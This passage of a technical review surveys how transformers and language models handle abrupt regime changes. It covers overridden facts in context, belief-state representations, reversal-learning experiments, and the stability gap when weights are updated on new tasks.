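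Together with the results of Dudley and colleagues, this suggests that a transformer learns to discard outdated examples only if its training sequences contain changes. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the two studies also used different functions and different numbers of inputs. Dudley and colleagues tested only change points within the range their networks had seen in training. A network that recovers well from a change at step 12 might recover poorly from one at step 25, or from a second change in the same sequence.

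### Overridden facts in language models

Language models can struggle to track updates in their context, even though text contains many corrections and updates. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of names and values in which new values kept replacing old ones, then asked for the latest value of each name. Accuracy fell towards zero, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of overwritten information, even though the latest values came just before the question. The wrong answers were values that had already been replaced. Telling the models to ignore earlier input helped only a little.

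In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) compared how well 39 models, with 1 billion to 2.5 trillion parameters, recalled the first and latest values of information that was repeatedly updated. They found a systematic bias towards the first value that was not limited to small models. As updates accumulated, accuracy on the first value declined smoothly, whereas accuracy on the latest value could collapse.

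*Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) tests an extreme case, in which a context of 16,000 tokens gives a variable the same value about 100 times and then a new value once, near the end. Phi-3.5-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, returned the new value in only 27 of 100 trials. Liao calls this failure state inertia and attributes it to how attention divides its weight. If all 101 statements score equally, the new one gets about 1% of the weight. To get half, it must score higher than each of the others by ln 100, or about 4.6, and this margin grows with the logarithm of the number of old statements. This explanation fits the decline that Wang and Sun measured, but it does not prove that attention is the cause.

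In a noisy series, a predictor can sensibly treat one unusual value after 100 consistent ones as an outlier. But when someone sets a variable to a new value, that single statement makes all the earlier ones obsolete.

Liao's remedy subtracts a penalty from each attention score and fine-tunes the model to prefer current answers over outdated ones. The penalty grows with the number of conversation turns since a statement was made, but the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) is exempt. Together, the two changes raised accuracy in the 16,000-token test from 27% to 78%. With old statements spread evenly over 45 turns, the penalty alone would cut their combined weight to about a third, so the fine-tuning probably contributed too.

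The modified model also did better in ordinary conversations, where another language model, acting as a judge, preferred its answers to the original's in 54.9% of comparisons. With only the penalty or only the fine-tuning, the figure was about 48%. Prompting the original model to prioritise the latest message did not solve the problem, and gave a figure of 44.1%.

The gains were smaller in programming conversations of about 8,000 tokens, where the user changed a requirement at the end. The original model kept to the old requirement in 41.5% of cases, and the modified one in 37.4%. The failure rate fell from 40% to 15% for tests that had to stop using real external systems, but rose from 12% to 33% for urgent security fixes. Liao also proposes adjusting the penalty according to how similar the new message is to earlier ones. This version did better on security fixes but worse on the tests.

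How well a model adapts also depends on what changes. The original model switched to modern slang every time after a long conversation in Shakespearean English, but it switched to a table in only 25% of cases after a long run of logs in JSON, a structured data format. All of these studies predate the strongest current models, which may fail at different rates.

### What makes a network rely on its context

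A network can also ignore its context and give an answer stored in its weights. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, studied how the training data influence whether it does this. They varied how much a task stays the same from one training step to the next (environmental stability) and how accurately the examples in the context reflect the current task (cue reliability).

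In one of Ku and colleagues' tasks, each of 1,623 handwritten characters had a hidden label, 0 or 1. The network received two labelled images and then a third showing the same character as one of the first two. It could copy the third image's label from the context or recall it from its weights. The researchers varied stability by changing how often the hidden labels flipped during training, and reliability by making some of the labels in the context wrong. In the other task, the network had to predict points on a sine wave from ten examples, and the wave's height and position changed during training.

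Each network was then tested on contexts that contradicted the current training task, to see whether its predictions followed the context or what its weights had learned. In both tasks, networks generally relied on their weights in stable environments and on the context in changing environments with accurate examples. In the character task, once labels flipped more than about once every 40 training steps, which one a network followed depended mainly on how accurate the context was. This is probably because the network had little chance to learn each label before it flipped. Each step used 128 sequences, so by a rough count the network had to label a given character about once every 13 steps, or about three times between flips.

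A long stable period in training can remove a predictor's ability to adapt after its weights are frozen. If the regime changes after training ends, a network that relies on its weights will keep giving the old answer even when its context contains clear examples of the new rule.

Learning to ignore outdated examples in the context seems to require changes within training sequences, even when changes between sequences are frequent. Rød and colleagues trained their networks on sequences that each had new weights, so the networks had to learn from context, but they still failed to discard the outdated part of it.

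Whether a network relies on context or weights can also change during training, partly because one is easier to learn to use than the other. Copying a label from the context is simple for a transformer, while memorising 1,623 labels takes a long time. In a completely stable environment, networks first copied from the context and then gradually shifted to their weights, but if the labels in the context were always correct, they continued to rely strongly on the context. For the sine waves, networks relied on their weights first and the context later, because learning an approximate curve is easier than learning to fit one from examples.

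Ku and colleagues tested this explanation by reducing the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, which made memorising easier. In a nearly stable environment, networks with 100 characters relied first on their weights and later on the context, whereas those with 1,623 relied more on the context throughout.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, also studied networks that lose the ability to learn from context after long training. A hybrid strategy replaced it, which still used the context but combined it with information stored in the weights.

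## How internal representations change within a context

When a network with fixed weights adapts to a new regime, only its activations can change. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics, predicts what these activations should contain. To predict as well as possible, a network has to track the probability of each hidden state the process could be in, given the data so far. These probabilities are called the belief state.

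### Beliefs as points in a space

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence by moving between hidden states and emitting a token at each move. An observer receives the tokens but not the states. Write the belief state as a row of probabilities η, and let the table T⁽ˣ⁾ hold, for every pair of states i and j, the probability that a process in state i emits token x and moves to state j. After each token, Bayes' rule gives the update

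η ← ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With three hidden states, η is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for complete uncertainty. Every new token moves the point.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the next token of Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. They did not give it the hidden states. The possible belief states for Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, inside a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 final-layer activations to the true belief state. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, even on data not used to fit the map. When the researchers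 shuffled the beliefs among the inputs before fitting, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, the belief state and the next-token probabilities carry the same information, so the network trained on it might have encoded only its next prediction. A second process had 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions further ahead. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore distinguished between belief states even when they differed only in their predictions beyond the next token. Shai and colleagues did not test how the network computes updates to the belief state.

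They also used only processes that never change, but a regime can be part of the hidden state. Suppose a network has learned that the mean in the running example is either 0 or 3. Its belief is a single number p, the probability that the mean is 3, and its best prediction is 3p. If the regime switches with probability 0.01 at each step, p equals the weight that fixed share gives to expert B. If the network represents this belief linearly, two observations of 3 should move its activations along one direction, to about the middle after the first and close to the p = 1 end after the second.

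The theory also predicts when a network will recover slowly. If each training sequence comes from a single regime, the ideal belief makes no allowance for a switch. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) covers the simplest case, with transformers trained on sequences that each come from one of two biased coins. The ideal belief for such sequences recovers from a switch more slowly the longer the old regime lasted, as does the standard method for combining experts. Rød and colleagues found an error in the same direction in networks trained without switches.

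The number of possible states grows quickly in realistic settings. Representing a joint belief about ten independent two-state processes takes 1,023 numbers, while representing a separate belief about each process takes only ten in total. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports evidence that transformers represent the beliefs separately.

### Beliefs in large language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested whether language models represent belief states for a process they first encounter in a prompt. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on the last 5,000 letters recovered the belief state with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best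 layer.

The researchers then replaced the activations at the last ten positions with the pattern for a different belief. The model's predictions moved towards those implied by the inserted belief, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect. So the models use at least part of what the probes find, though that part could be just the next-token probabilities, which any belief state contains.

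The activations also held information that the models failed to use. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters. For most models and processes, a readout trained on a single layer's activations did better than the model's own output.

Every sequence came from one process, so the study did not test regime changes. The long initial phase suggests that, after a switch to an unfamiliar process, the model could need thousands of tokens to learn it. Adapting to a switch between two processes that the model has already identified could be much faster, because the model would only need to update its estimate of which one is active.

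### Familiar words in a new arrangement

A context can also change how a model represents words it learned in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a random walk on the grid, moving from each word to one of its neighbours, and gave the resulting list of words to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to continue the list, and the prompt did not describe the grid.

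The researchers averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which they differed most. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid. In a similar test with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their meanings would suggest. In a later layer they were on opposite sides, as they were on the ring.

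To measure this reorganisation, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar representations. As the context grew, it reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. The energy would also be low if all words had the same representation, but the plots rule this out.

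A model's predictions can follow a new regime while the old structure remains more prominent in its activations. Language models normally represent the days of the week as a ring in calendar order. When Park and colleagues put the days on a ring in scrambled order, the calendar ring remained in the first two principal components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the new order.

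A simple mechanism could produce such a map without any inference about the grid. If attention adds a fraction of the previous word's activation to each word's activation, then over a long walk each word's average activation will include a contribution from all its neighbours. Neighbours therefore become more alike, and the energy falls.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate copying from inference by mixing walks on two different graphs in one context. At intermediate mixtures, the activations encoded both graphs, in perpendicular sets of directions. Transplanting late-layer activations from one prompt into another almost fully transferred the preference for one graph. They conclude that the model infers the structure and copies recent transitions in parallel. Finding both graphs in the activations doesn't prove this on its own, since words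 that absorbed neighbours from both graphs could also carry traces of both.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against pure copying. The words in its prompts came from a walk on a hidden grid of 16 places, each of which could emit any of four words, and some word pairs were withheld. Gemma 2 27B gave higher scores to words from neighbouring places even when the pair had never occurred together. The four words at each place were related in meaning, which probably made this easier.

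Hosseini and colleagues mainly studied the path that activations take from one token to the next. They measured the angle between successive steps, which is 0 if the path is straight, and compared it between the first layer and later ones. In a walk on a six-by-six grid, paths in the middle layers became straighter as the context grew. Across five context lengths, the average straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid neighbours.

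This pattern did not carry over to question-and-answer prompts. When the model learned from examples to name the capital of a country, its path became steadily straighter only over the fixed formatting between question and answer. The path over the answers did not change consistently, even when the model answered correctly. In a set of riddles, the path became less straight with more examples. Straightening can therefore be a sign of adaptation in one kind of context and be absent in another. The study covered only one model family and did not test whether straighter paths improve predictions.

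### When a model encodes structure but does not use it

In the grid experiments, the model could use its new representations immediately. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) added a short delay in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They gave four open models (4 to 27 billion parameters) walks over grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to name a valid next word in its reply, after a few formatting tokens.

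The models usually succeeded in the first condition and struggled in the second. Their representations during the walk were about equally good in both, and if anything slightly better when the walk was in the user's message. A longer walk did not solve the problem.

In a harder task, the models had to use the grid to apply a rule. The prompt gave the walk, then examples of the rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it, and then a new word to replace. On the four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead of the walk, some models exceeded 75%, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty.

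Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning that a probe can read them but the model does not use them for the task. They also found that when the words reappeared in the examples of the rule, their representations reflected the grid less accurately than during the walk. So the models may have failed to carry the structure over to the examples, rather than carrying it over and not using it. A probe can therefore show that a model represents a new regime at one position in its context without showing that the model will use that information later.

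GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out intermediate reasoning before answering, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the task almost perfectly. Both models are now more than a year old.

### A reversal without a cue

None of these experiments contains an abrupt change to a known rule. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) tests such a change with a reversal-learning task based on a study of neurons in the human hippocampus. Each session uses four nonsense words, such as "baf", "teq", "zir" and "dru". On each trial, the model receives one word and must answer "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5.

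The task has two hidden contexts, or regimes, and every correct answer in one is wrong in the other. If "baf" and "teq" require "left" in the first regime, they require "right" in the second. The regime switches without a cue after each block of 15 to 32 trials, and a session has 10 to 16 blocks. The prompt contains one line for each past trial, with the word, the correct answer and the reward.

A model that has learned the old rule will get the first trial after a switch wrong, because that trial is its first evidence that the rule has reversed. The next trial with a different word shows how the model adapts. If it relearns each word separately, it will repeat the old answer and be wrong again, but if it infers a complete reversal, it will be right even though it has seen no evidence about that word since the switch.

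Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions with each of 11 open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. After checking that the model had learned the rule by the end of each block, they classed a session as showing inference if accuracy on the informative trials was significantly above 50%. In these sessions, accuracy fell to nearly 0 on the first trial after a switch and rose to about 80% on the informative trial. In the other sessions, it recovered gradually.

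This recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers selected sessions by their accuracy on the same trial that shows it. With one informative trial per switch, a session with ten switches needs nine correct answers to pass the test, and one with 15 switches needs 12. The sessions that pass are therefore almost certain to show an accuracy of around 80% or more. Any model that has learned the old rule will also show the drop to nearly 0.

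The share of sessions that pass is more informative. A model that guessed would pass less than 5% of the time, and one that relearned each word separately would almost never pass. The open models passed in 16.2% of sessions, so some of them probably inferred the reversal, although their average accuracy on the informative trials was only 45%. Larger models passed more often, with a correlation of 0.83 between pass rate and the logarithm of parameter count. Proprietary models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 generally did better than the open ones. People did better still, but Zeng and Wang had excluded the 17 of 58 participants whose overall accuracy was below 80%.

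The prompt always contained the correct answer, whatever the model had chosen, so it is slightly misleading to say that the open models recovered after one error. They never saw a record of their own mistakes, only a line that contradicted earlier ones, for example "baf" with "right" after many lines with "left". With only two possible answers, such a line gives the same information as a record of the mistake, but it does not test how a model responds to its own failures.

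### Does the representation separate the rule from the word?

A model could represent the regime in the same way for every word, which would let it infer a reversal from one word and apply it to another. Zeng and Wang used activations from the model's intermediate layers to measure whether it does this. They sorted trials into eight conditions, one for each combination of regime, correct answer and reward.

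Cross-condition generalisation tests whether a classifier works on conditions it was not fitted to. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to distinguish the regimes using three conditions from each, then tested it on the remaining two. They repeated this for all 16 choices of held-out conditions and averaged the accuracy. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

The parallelism score compares directions. It pairs each condition in one regime with a condition in the other and takes the difference v between their average activations. This gives four difference vectors, and the score is

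PS = max over pairings of the average of cos(vₐ, v_b),

where the average runs over all pairs of difference vectors. The score is 1 if they are all parallel and around 0 if they are perpendicular.

A simplified case with two words shows why an ordinary probe is not enough. Suppose a regime switch raises the activity of unit 1 when the word is "baf" and of unit 2 when the word is "teq". A classifier fitted to both words can use both units to identify the regime perfectly, but one fitted only to "baf" uses unit 1 and performs at chance on "teq". The difference vectors for the two words are perpendicular. If the switch instead raises the same unit for both words, the classifier fitted to "baf" also works on "teq", and the vectors are parallel.

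The table shows how well the regime could be read from the activations, averaged over the two groups of sessions.

| Time of measurement | Measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the word appears | Ordinary classifier accuracy | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Before the word appears | Cross-condition generalisation | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Before the word appears | Parallelism score | 0.60 | 0.70 |
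| Just before the answer | Ordinary classifier accuracy | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Just before the answer | Cross-condition generalisation | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Just before the answer | Parallelism score | 0.47 | 0.55 |

All the scores were higher in sessions with inference, and the difference just before the answer was largest in the higher layers. The models represented the word's identity almost perfectly in both groups of sessions, so the difference was specific to the regime.

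Even in sessions without inference, a classifier could identify the regime with about 90% accuracy before the word appeared. This resembles the gap that Lepori and colleagues found between encoding and use. But most trials come well after a switch, when many recent lines show the current rule, and the analysis used only trials that the model got right. The scores therefore mainly reflect stable stretches and do not show whether the representation of the regime changes immediately after the first surprising line, which fast recovery requires.

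Model size could also explain part of the difference. Larger models passed the inference test more often, and the comparison pooled sessions from all models. The group with inference therefore contained more sessions from large models, which may have more regular representations for other reasons.

Zeng and Wang also report that the geometry was weaker on trials that the model got wrong. This is partly unavoidable because those trials include the first ones after a switch, when the activations can only reflect the old regime but the analysis labels them with the new one.

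In sessions with inference, attention shifted more around the change point, and larger shifts were moderately correlated with more regular geometry, with correlations of at most 0.44.

### Changing the geometry directly

In the first of two interventions, Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models to predict answers and rewards in new sessions of the task, with different nonsense words. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, accuracy on the informative trials from 45% to 77%, and the parallelism score from 0.48 to 0.64. These results fit the finding that transformers learn to discard outdated examples when their training sequences contain changes. They don't show that the geometry caused the improvement, because fine-tuning could have changed both independently.

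The second intervention targeted the geometry. The researchers stopped training the models to predict text and trained them only to make certain difference vectors parallel: those between regimes, between answers and between rewards. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Accuracy on the informative trials rose less, from 45% to 63%, because the share depends on how many sessions cross a threshold. Applying the constraint to the middle layers raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, and applying it to the higher layers raised it by 21. For the lower layers, the increase was only 5 points and was not statistically significant.

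This is better evidence that geometry matters, but it has another possible explanation. The training used the true regime, correct answer and reward for each trial to decide which vectors should be parallel, so it gave the network information about the task as well as constraining its geometry. A useful control would train the network to represent the same labels without requiring parallel directions. If inference improved just as much, the parallel geometry would not be the cause. The stronger effect in higher layers is also ambiguous, because changes closer to the output may affect answers more, whatever their form.

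### Reversals in other models

A model trained on reversals can still fail to respond clearly to one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments, including one with repeated reversals. In the test, Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, and the rewarded option changed once. Over 32 simulated runs, it moved away from the old option only weakly on average, and in some runs not at all.

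Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested newer models on a more practical kind of reversal. Agents received three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked reliably, and which one could change without notice. DeepSeek V4 Pro often committed to one group early and kept using it after it had stopped working. GPT-5.5 completed most tasks after a change, but it kept calling the unreliable groups alongside the reliable one, which is a sensible precaution if extra calls use few resources.

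Ye measured the share of each agent's calls that went to the reliable group after each change, and multiplied these shares to get the agent's score. Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only from 0.13 to 0.15 for the less capable MiMo-V2.5. GPT-5.5 could therefore follow the changes using the information in its context, but did not do so consistently without the instruction. Ye did not record activations, so the experiment does not show whether the instruction changed how the models represented the tools or only how they chose between them.

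## The first weight updates after a change

A network that updates its weights can learn a new regime permanently instead of inferring it again from each context. But its first few updates after a change point can damage what it already knew. Gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way,

w ← w − α∇L(w),

where α is the learning rate. In the running example, with a single stored number m and squared error, the gradient is −2(y − m), so the update is an exponential average with a gain of 2α. Once m has settled in the old regime, the gradient averages zero. At the first observation after the jump, it averages −6. In a large network, a similar jolt reaches many weights at once, including weights that other, still correct predictions depend on.

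### A step that helps one task and harms another

Take a linear predictor with two weights, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The old task has a single input, (1, 0), with target 1. The new task also has a single input, (1, 1), with target 4. The losses are

L_old = (w₁ − 1)² and L_new = (w₁ + w₂ − 4)².

Suppose training on the old task ended at weights (1, 0). The weights (1, 3) solve both tasks, and the predictor could reach them by changing only w₂, which would keep the old loss at zero throughout.

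Gradient descent takes a different route, even when it minimises the sum of both losses. At (1, 0) the old loss has no gradient, because the predictor already solves the old task, while the new loss has the gradient (−6, −6). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step leads to (1.6, 0.6). The new loss falls from 9 to 3.24, but the old loss rises from 0 to 0.36. The old loss now has a gradient that pushes w₁ back towards 1, but the new loss's opposing gradient is larger at first, so w₁ keeps rising. The old loss peaks at 0.83 after three steps and doesn't fall below 0.01 until step 33.

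### The stability gap

*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) reports this pattern in real networks and names it the stability gap, a temporary drop in performance on earlier tasks just after training on a new task begins. Researchers had mostly missed it because they tested networks only at the end of each task, while De Lange and colleagues tested after every update. In one experiment, a network learned 100 classes of photographs, five at a time, while replaying a small store of earlier examples. Its final accuracy averaged 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy that each earlier task reached along the way averaged 0.5%.

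Larger changes cause larger temporary drops in accuracy. When each new task rotated handwritten digits by a further 80 degrees instead of 10, final accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower, but the average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

De Lange and colleagues explain the drop in the same way as the two-weight example. When the new task begins, the network has already fitted the replayed examples, so the gradient from those examples is close to zero and the new task's gradient dominates. Some methods use no old examples and penalise changes to the weights or outputs instead. The gradient of this penalty is exactly zero at the first update, because the weights and outputs have not changed yet.

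A small store of examples gives only a rough estimate of the old loss, so the gap could still be ordinary forgetting. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, ruled this out by training on all the old data together with the new. In one test, a network sorted photographs into 20 broad categories over five tasks, each of which introduced a different kind of object for every category. The average minimum accuracy on earlier tasks was 42.9%, compared with a final average of 52.4%. Since no old data was missing and the objective included the full loss on the old tasks, the dip must come from the path that training takes.

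There is probably a path to the new solution along which the loss stays low. Hess and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which joint training started from one task's solution and ended at weights connected to it by a straight line of low loss. To steer training along such a path, they tried gradient projection, which removes the part of each step that would raise the old loss. Projection cannot help with the first step, when the old gradient is zero, so in the two-weight example it would hold the old loss at 0.36 after that step. In real networks it gave no consistent benefit. With limited replay on rotated digits, it raised the average minimum accuracy from 83.1% to 84.1% and final accuracy from 91.9% to 93.7%, but on the photograph categories final accuracy fell from 48.6% to 23.9%.

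The gap does not always accompany a regime change. Hess and colleagues found no clear gap on photographs when the network went through each task's data only once. Conversely, *Chunking* (2023) reports similar drops when training moves on to the next portion of the same dataset. Poor initial performance on new data can produce large gradients even if the process generating the data has not changed.

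### Agents that dip and recover

In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven studied the same question in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart in three tasks. The tasks had the same physics and rewards, but each presented the four measurements of the cart and pole in a different rotated or mirrored form, along with a label for the task. The researchers ran DQN and SAC-D, which choose between separate actions, and DDPG and SAC, which choose a continuous force, 50 times each. The agents kept practising all earlier tasks while they learned a new one, and the researchers tested them every 15 steps early in each task.

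With all four algorithms, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one switch and then recovered partly or fully. Pusch and colleagues also evaluated networks along the straight line between the weights at the end of one task and those at the end of the next. For SAC and SAC-D, average performance on the first task dipped during training but stayed close to its end-of-task level along the whole line, so these agents could have reached the same weights without the dip.

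For DQN and DDPG, performance also fell along the straight line. A curved path might still avoid the drop, so this does not show that the gap is unavoidable for them. A reinforcement learning agent also collects its own data, so a bad update may worsen the data for the next one, which does not happen with a fixed set of photographs.

### Stale averages in the optimiser

Most networks are trained with momentum rather than plain gradient descent, so each update moves the weights along a running average of past gradients. With the usual momentum setting of 0.9, gradients from before a switch keep almost half of their original influence after seven updates. Until they fade, they push the weights in directions that suited the old task.

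Adam, one of the most common optimisers, also adjusts the size of each step. It keeps an average m of recent gradients and an average v of their squares,

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g, v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²,

and moves each weight by αm/√v. Suppose that the old gradients had shrunk almost to zero and every new gradient equals g. The first step is then α · 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2α, and the steps grow to about 6.6α by the 12th update, because v adjusts much more slowly than m. If the optimiser starts afresh, a built-in correction makes each of these steps exactly α. In practice, random variation between batches keeps v from shrinking so far, so the effect is usually smaller.

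Resetting Adam's averages at the switch can shrink the stability gap or widen it. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, measured the gap as the average drop in first-task accuracy from its level before each switch. Resetting Adam reduced the gap from 28% to 13% when new digits arrived, but raised it from 38% to 56% on a set of varied photographs. Pusch and colleagues found the gap in their agents whether or not they reset the optimiser.

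Momentum builds up along the new gradient even when its running average starts from zero. In the two-weight example, this raises the peak of the old loss from 0.83 to 3.35.

Without any old data, a reset makes even less difference. In *STABLE*, Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on modules inside a frozen image network on 100 tasks in a row. Final accuracy was 0.66% with ordinary Adam and 0.77% with resets. Their own optimiser pulls the weights back towards their values at the last task switch. The pull strengthens when the weights move beyond a set distance and relaxes when they return. This raised accuracy to 73.1%, compared with 79.9% for training on all tasks at once. These accuracies reflect lasting as well as temporary forgetting, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the first few updates. A tighter limit on distance also leaves the network less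 room to learn the new task.

### Easing into the new loss

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a gradual handover in July. Instead of switching at once from the old loss to the new one, the network minimises

(1 − a)L_old + aL_new,

where a rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a chosen number of updates. For tests of the stability gap, they used a version that keeps some weight on old examples afterwards, and it made the dip much smaller on a sequence of photograph tasks.

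Smoothing the change slows early progress on the new task. In the two-weight example, suppose the old loss keeps its full weight while the weight of the new loss rises from 0 to 1 over 50 steps. The peak of the old loss falls from 0.83 to 0.21, but the new loss takes 34 steps instead of 13 to drop below 0.1. Smoothing also requires stored old data, or at least old targets, and extra computation while both losses are active.

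The slow start can help over a longer run. Patil and colleagues trained a small network on 100 tasks in succession, with 20,000 updates each, and evaluated it only on the current task. In one series, each task scrambled the pictures' pixels in a new way, and in the other, each task reassigned the labels. Smoothing improved accuracy on both training and test pictures in both series. The best duration was 500 updates for scrambled pixels and 5,000 for reassigned labels, while smoothing throughout the 20,000 updates made the network worse. For scrambled pixels, starting each task with a low learning rate worked about as well as smoothing, so the old loss may not have contributed much there. For reassigned labels, the low learning rate had little effect.

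In a larger test, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was adapted to new kinds of pictures such as sketches and paintings. The baseline was ordinary replay, which weights the old and new losses equally.

| Use of the old loss | Accuracy on new pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 14.0% |
| Replay for the first 10% of training | 76.0% | 68.2% |
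| Smoothing for the first 10% | 76.2% | 68.3% |
| Replay throughout | 76.2% | 83.9% |
| Smoothing throughout | 76.4% | 83.9% |

On ImageNet, almost all the benefit came from including old data. Compared with replay of the same duration, smoothing improved results on the new images by at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

The improvement was larger for simulated robots that first learned from recorded data and then practised for themselves. Their average score was 77.6 with smoothing and 58.2 with an abrupt switch. Patil and colleagues compared several handover durations and chose one for each group of tasks, which probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. Tasks with rare rewards needed a handover five times as long as the others, so a duration that works for one regime change may not suit another.

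### Turning up the gain

The method of Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues needs no signal that a switch has happened. It imitates noradrenaline, a chemical that makes neurons respond more strongly after unexpected events. The network computes its predictions with weights gw, where w are the weights that training updates and g is a shared gain. After each update,

g ← 0.9g + 0.1 + ηH,

where H is the entropy of the network's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, and η sets the strength of the response. With η = 0.4, as in one of the experiments, sustained uncertainty equal to a coin flip between two classes would raise the gain from 1 to about 3.8.

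A higher gain speeds up learning, because the step in gw grows with g². It also makes predictions more confident. In the study's simplest networks, which have no constant terms, it does this without changing which class scores highest. The confidence seems to matter, since the researchers got the largest gap of all their variants when they applied the same uncertainty signal to the learning rate alone.

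The table shows the average drop in first-task accuracy under joint training.

| New task brings | Plain gradient descent | Momentum | Adam | Gain modulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New digits | 3.4% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 1.7% |
| New vehicles or animals | 24.1% | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.4% |
| New classes of varied photographs | 33.2% | 40.9% | 38.4% | 30.0% |
| Rotated digits | 5.3% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 5.4% |
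| New objects in familiar categories | 24.3% | 23.2% | 25.6% | 22.4% |

Gain modulation clearly beat plain gradient descent only in the first two rows, and for digits that difference was within the variation between runs. In the tests on photographs, the gain applied only to the readout, and the rest of the network learned with momentum.

How much it slows learning is less clear than for smoothing, because the study compared accuracy after a fixed number of updates. By then, Adam had slightly higher average first-task accuracy on rotated digits (95.8% against 94.9%) and on familiar categories (69.2% against 68.7%). Variants with a constant gain, or with a gain that did not persist between updates, also had small gaps but learned the new tasks less well, so a small gap can just mean that a network is learning slowly.

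### Which layers move

Some regime changes require changing only one layer of the network. If the new regime permutes the pixels, so that the input x becomes Px, replacing the first layer's weights W with WPᵀ restores every activation exactly, because WPᵀPx = Wx. If it reassigns the labels, only the readout's outputs need reordering. Ordinary training, however, changes the other layers too.

Early weight updates can damage pretrained features. *Fine-tuning can distort pretrained features and underperform out-of-distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared training a whole pretrained network with training only a new readout. Across ten datasets, full training was about 2 percentage points more accurate on data like the training data but 7 points less accurate on shifted data. Because a new readout starts out wrong, its large errors alter the features beneath it before the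 readout has learned to use them. The paper proposed training the readout first and then the whole network.

*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the best layers to train depend on the shift. Training only the first layers worked best for blurred or noisy images, while training the last layers worked better when the relation between features and labels had changed. This matches the examples of pixels and labels, but choosing layers this way requires knowing what kind of change has happened.

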